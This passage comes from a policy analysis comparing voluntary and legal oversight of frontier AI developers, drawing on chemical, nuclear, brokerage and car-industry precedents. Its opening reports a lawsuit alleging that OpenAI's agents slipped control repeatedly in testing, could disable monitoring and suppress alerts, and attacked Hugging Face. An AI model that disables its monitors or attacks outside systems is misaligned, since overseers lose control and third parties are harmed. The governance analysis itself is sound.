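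According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean there were 80 cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

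OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. If other developers have the same problem, that might help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards. Pointing to other developers is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. If disclosures are mainly used against the companies that make them, other developers may investigate less or write less down. But if disclosure protected a company from every claim, it could test carelessly and avoid liability by publishing a report. A court could reduce both risks by reserving the largest penalties for misleading statements and giving credit for prompt disclosure.

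The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. Each penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of its many misleading communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

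A court order could matter more than the money. The suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If Bonta won, a judge could set safety conditions for a developer's internal tests, which SB 53 doesn't let any state official do. But those conditions would apply to only one company, perhaps years after the tests in question. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

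### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. This was not a finding that any of them had broken the law. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the White House Accord, so he needs the cooperation of companies his agency is investigating.

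The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually seeks an order that tells the company what to do, often for 20 years, and can then pursue large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012, Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. An AI developer's promise to isolate its test systems could become binding through a similar order, with a penalty large enough to matter even to a company that expected to gain $2 billion. But Facebook's penalty came seven years after the order, and a frontier developer would have replaced its models many times by then.

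## When does voluntary oversight work as well as law?

Voluntary AI agreements and AI safety laws are too new to compare their results. Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades, with very different degrees of legal backing, so their records are a better guide.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly report on its progress. No outsider had to check these reports, and in its first decade the association expelled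 nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no threat of punishment.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members were usually larger, they compared each plant's emissions with an estimate for a typical plant of the same size and type, which made the comparison between members and non-members fair.

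Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the study suggests that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement but doesn't prove that it made them worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have pointed to its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

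The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One likely reason for the better result is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary scheme for AI may similarly do more to prevent public embarrassments than to reduce harms that are hard to trace to a developer.

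From 2005, the association required outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 plants to compare members with non-members before and after the change, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The study could have missed a small effect because accidents are rare. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the White House Accord's auditors alone can make a voluntary scheme work.

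Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after the industry's crisis, but less once the programme existed. This protection helped the programme's members, but it also reduced the pressure that had led them to start it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

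In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees judges INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). It had four kinds of support that Responsible Care mostly lacked.

First, an accident at one plant could make every operator lose money as well as public trust. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all the other reactor owners have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Each reactor's share can now be well over $100 million. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in how safely the others ran their plants.

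Second, INPO's inspectors know the work, because their teams include experienced staff from other plants who can tell whether a control room is safe or just tidy. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers.

The third support was insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO as closely linked to the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own. Another blogger, jackdevanney, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

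Finally, when persuasion failed, INPO relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO also forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer of one plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the NRC, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

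The operators also had less to lose than AI developers do by being open with each other. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a utility in Ohio could admit a weakness to one in Georgia without losing customers. An AI developer that admitted a weakness to another developer might lose a contract.

INPO's record is harder to interpret than Responsible Care's because every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so some of the improvement is probably due to law. And INPO has missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents the public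 from judging the inspectors.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Several companies developing new reactors are reluctant to join INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), so INPO may now have to work without full membership. The NRC will still regulate companies that stay out, but no American regulator has comparable power over an AI developer that ignores a voluntary scheme.

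### How FINRA works

FINRA, which Hassabis took as the model for his standards body, is a private organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join it. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most new rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members fund FINRA, but people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even this protection can weaken as outside members acquire conflicts of interest.

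FINRA imposed its largest penalty in 2021, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $13 million, partly over system failures that had locked them out of their accounts. The total was about 7 per cent of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, far more than a trade association could collect.

Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with its members. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who says that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consultancy that examined FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it used public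 records that anyone can check.

These failures don't show that a government agency would have done better. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA while he ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, but the SEC, a government agency, also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings. Bennett's complaint about fines would also apply to most of the AI laws.

FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. An AI version that depended on a handful of developers for its income couldn't expel one without losing much of that income. A 2024 federal appeals court ruling may also limit what such a body could do alone. The court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. If Congress let a private body block AI models, it would be wise to provide a quick government review of each block.

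### What the threat of a law is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, explain why companies agree to measures that no law requires. In simple form, a company accepts a voluntary measure if

cost of the measure ≤ chance of a law × cost of that law.

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million. If the company thinks the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, it will accept voluntary measures that cost up to $30 million to avoid it. At a 5 per cent chance, it will accept only $5 million. Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research that found voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly.

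At the assumed rate of $0.25 billion a week, the six-week delay in the simple case would cost $1.5 billion. If the developer expects a law to cost it $5 billion over several years, a 30 per cent chance of that law is just enough to justify the full delay, and a 5 per cent chance is enough to justify one week.

A government weakens its own voluntary schemes when it announces that it will not regulate. President Trump wants developers to honour the White House Accord, but his opposition to federal legislation gives them less reason to do anything expensive under it. Developers still face the threat of regulation, because the next Congress, the states and the European Union could all act. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with anything as strict, it would remove part of that threat.

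A government that prefers voluntary action could pass a law that takes effect only if the voluntary scheme fails. For example, Congress could make outside review mandatory from 2028 unless an independent body certified that every frontier developer had already submitted to it. Each developer would know that refusing would almost certainly bring the law into force, so it would accept almost any measure less burdensome than the law.

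The formula leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as wanting to keep customers or do the right thing. It also assumes that companies oppose a law, but Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for one. A developer that already plans to be careful may gain from a law that slows its less careful rivals. The threat of a law matters most for developers that the law would hurt.

Companies can also act early to weaken the threat. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, point out that a regulator has less reason to fight for a law once a company has already made some improvement. In the $100 million example, suppose the company spends $10 million on visible safety measures before any talks begin, and the chance of a law falls from 30 to 12 per cent. If no law passes, the company is out only the $10 million. The most it would now spend in total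 under a voluntary agreement is

0.12 × $100m + 0.88 × $10m = $20.8m,

down from $30 million. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early action of this kind leaves the public worse off if the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, but better off if the regulator's only option is a law. Their result depends on the regulator being able to change a law's chance of passing, and it disappears if the regulator can influence only how strict the law is. For AI, it is at least a reason not to treat a new voluntary promise as grounds for dropping a bill.

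### What happened to Europe's car agreement

In 1998, European carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They made steady progress at first, but customers were buying heavier and more powerful cars, and each further reduction cost more. In 2008, the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams. The EU then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for companies that missed their targets, and the industry met it two years early.

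A supporter of AI legislation might expect a developer to keep a voluntary promise for years while doing so takes a few days of testing, then break it for the first model whose delay would cost billions.

However, the law measured emissions with a laboratory test that had hardly changed since the 1990s, and carmakers had learned to do well on it. In 2001, a typical new car emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the test. By 2015, the gap was about 40 per cent, so much of the official improvement never happened on the road. The EU didn't start to replace the test until 2017. The voluntary agreement had used the same test, but the law's fines gave carmakers a stronger reason to exploit its flaws.

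People who fear early AI legislation can reasonably argue that it would work less well for AI than for cars. Cars change slowly, and everyone agrees on what a gram of carbon dioxide is. A law that named today's best AI safety tests could soon certify models that had learned to pass them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's results on one day. They also recommend treating early findings as provisional.

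Early laws can protect the leading companies from competition. A compulsory review that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns $200 million. The leaders may also have helped to design the tests. Exemptions for small companies reduce this problem, but they leave a capable newcomer unreviewed.

Both arguments are good, and they concern different parts of a law. A legislature can require review without writing the tests into the statute.

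### Voluntary, binding and mixed forms

In a mixed system, the law makes membership or review compulsory, and a private body writes the detailed rules under government supervision. US brokerages, through FINRA, and the North American electricity grid are regulated this way. CEPA, a think tank, suggests that AI developers' existing commitments could grow into a similar body.

The power grid's reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. In 2005, Congress passed a law to make them compulsory, and since 2007 companies have faced fines for breaking them. An industry body still drafts the standards, but a federal commission has to approve them. The change to enforceable rules took four years after the blackout, even though the industry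 had already written most of them.

The table compares the three forms as they would probably work for AI.

| | Voluntary | Binding | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months | Usually years | Years to set up, then months for a new rule |
| Coverage of non-members | None | Any company that does business in the country, if the law says so | The same, because joining is compulsory |
| Sanctions | Bad publicity or expulsion | Fines, court orders or a ban on sale | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with an appeal to the government |
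| Access to information | Whatever members agree to show | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Similar to binding, if the law gives the body that power |
| Ease of revision | Easy, including for members who want weaker rules | Slow, unless officials can set the details | Fairly easy, with government approval |
| Effect on small developers | They can stay out, but may have no say in rules that customers come to expect | The law can exempt them, but otherwise the fixed costs hurt them most | Depends on the fees and on who sits on the board |

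Voluntary schemes are clearly faster than law, as the Accord's deadlines show. By contrast, the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, also argues that voluntary initiatives can use the companies' expertise and resources.

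The table makes access to information look more one-sided than it is. METR's employees at Anthropic probably see more than most officials could demand under a state law, because Anthropic wanted them there. But a company can end that access when the agreement expires, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to offer it. A law should therefore set a minimum level of access and let companies offer more.

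Small developers could do reasonably well under a mix of voluntary and legal oversight if the law protected them. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, and an AI oversight body could do the same for developers outside the top five. It could also charge fees in proportion to revenue.

The mixed form looks best on most rows of the table, but it could combine the faults of the other two forms. If the largest developers controlled the private body and the government approved whatever it proposed, those developers' rules would become compulsory for everyone. Public members on the board help only if they understand the subject well enough to disagree with the engineers.

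### Open-weight and foreign developers

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that a voluntary scheme can succeed even if some companies refuse to take part. In its example, two identical factories each emit 10 units of pollution, and the government threatens a tax unless they cut the total to 16. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns $100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with $64. A factory whose neighbour refuses to take part is therefore still better off making the whole cut itself, which meets the government's target.

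Voluntary oversight works for pollution because one factory's extra cuts make up for another's refusal to cut. One AI developer's extra safety work doesn't make up for another's lack of it in the same way. If a developer releases a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, a rival can't cancel the danger by making its own model safer.

Suppose six developers each release one model, and outside review reduces each model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Without review, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11 per cent. If five developers join a voluntary scheme, it falls to about 2.5 per cent. The developer that stays out accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining risk, so stricter reviews of the other five would hardly help.

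The outsider could well be a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models, according to Kahn. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body can't reach a company that doesn't join, a business that runs a model on its own computers, or someone who modifies a model with open weights.

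Law reaches further, but how far depends on how people get the model. If a foreign developer sells access over the internet, a government can make review a condition of selling in its market, as Hassabis proposes for the later stage of his plan. If the developer publishes the weights, a government can forbid local cloud companies from offering the model. That would stop most businesses from using it, but a criminal could still download a copy abroad and run it on rented computers. Neither approach would affect a model that a foreign government built for its own military, as Kahn notes.

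Restricting open models also has a downside. When Hugging Face was defending itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents, it turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on American ones got in the way, according to a Fortune headline that Kahn lists. A rule that kept every unreviewed model out of the country might have left the company less protected.

The time to review open weights is before they are published, and usually only the developer's home government can require that. A binding American law would therefore do much more than the Accord about foreign companies that sell in the United States, but only a little more about weights published in China. To close that gap, governments would have to agree to rely on each other's reviews.

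### What AI has in common with the successful cases

| Condition | Nuclear operators under INPO | Frontier AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | Yes | Yes, among the leaders |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Partly |
| Shared financial liability | Yes, by law | No |
| Skilled inspectors | Yes, including staff from other plants | Yes, but few of them independent |
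| Little competition between members | Yes | No |
| Agreed measures of safety | Mostly | No |
| A regulator that can shut down an operation | Yes | In the EU, it can withdraw a model; in the US, there is no regular procedure |
| Full coverage | Yes, until the new startups | No |

Shared reputation is the condition most likely to strengthen without government action. The attack on Hugging Face had some of the same effect as Three Mile Island, since the Accord followed within three months. But customers can distinguish between AI developers more easily than they could between nuclear plants, so a developer that avoids an accident might win business from one that doesn't.

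A legislature could make developers share liability for catastrophes. Suppose a law made each of five developers pay $500 million whenever any of them caused a catastrophe, and each had a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. Each developer would expect to lose $40 million a year because of its four rivals. If joint inspections halved the risk, each could pay up to $20 million a year for them and still save money.

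The developers would then have a financial reason to want strict inspectors in each other's offices. Because they compete, they would need to hire independent inspectors, whereas INPO's members send their own engineers. A foreign developer would have no reason to contribute unless the law made payment a condition of selling its models in the country.
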